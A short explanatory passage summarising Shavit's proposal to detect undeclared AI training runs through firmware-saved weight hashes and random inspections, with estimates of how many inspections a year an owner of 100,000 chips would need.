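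Shavit proposes detecting undeclared runs by having each chip's firmware save a hash of the weights in memory at random moments, about once every ten days. Inspectors would then ask for a transcript that explains each hash. For an owner of 100,000 chips, he calculates that about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of finding a hash saved during 30 days of undeclared training that used about 10²⁵ operations. That assumes each chip does 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly an H100's peak rate in 16 bits. At the NVFP4 speed measured on newer chips, the same training would occupy fewer chips, so inspectors would need about 1,400 inspections a year for the same chance.
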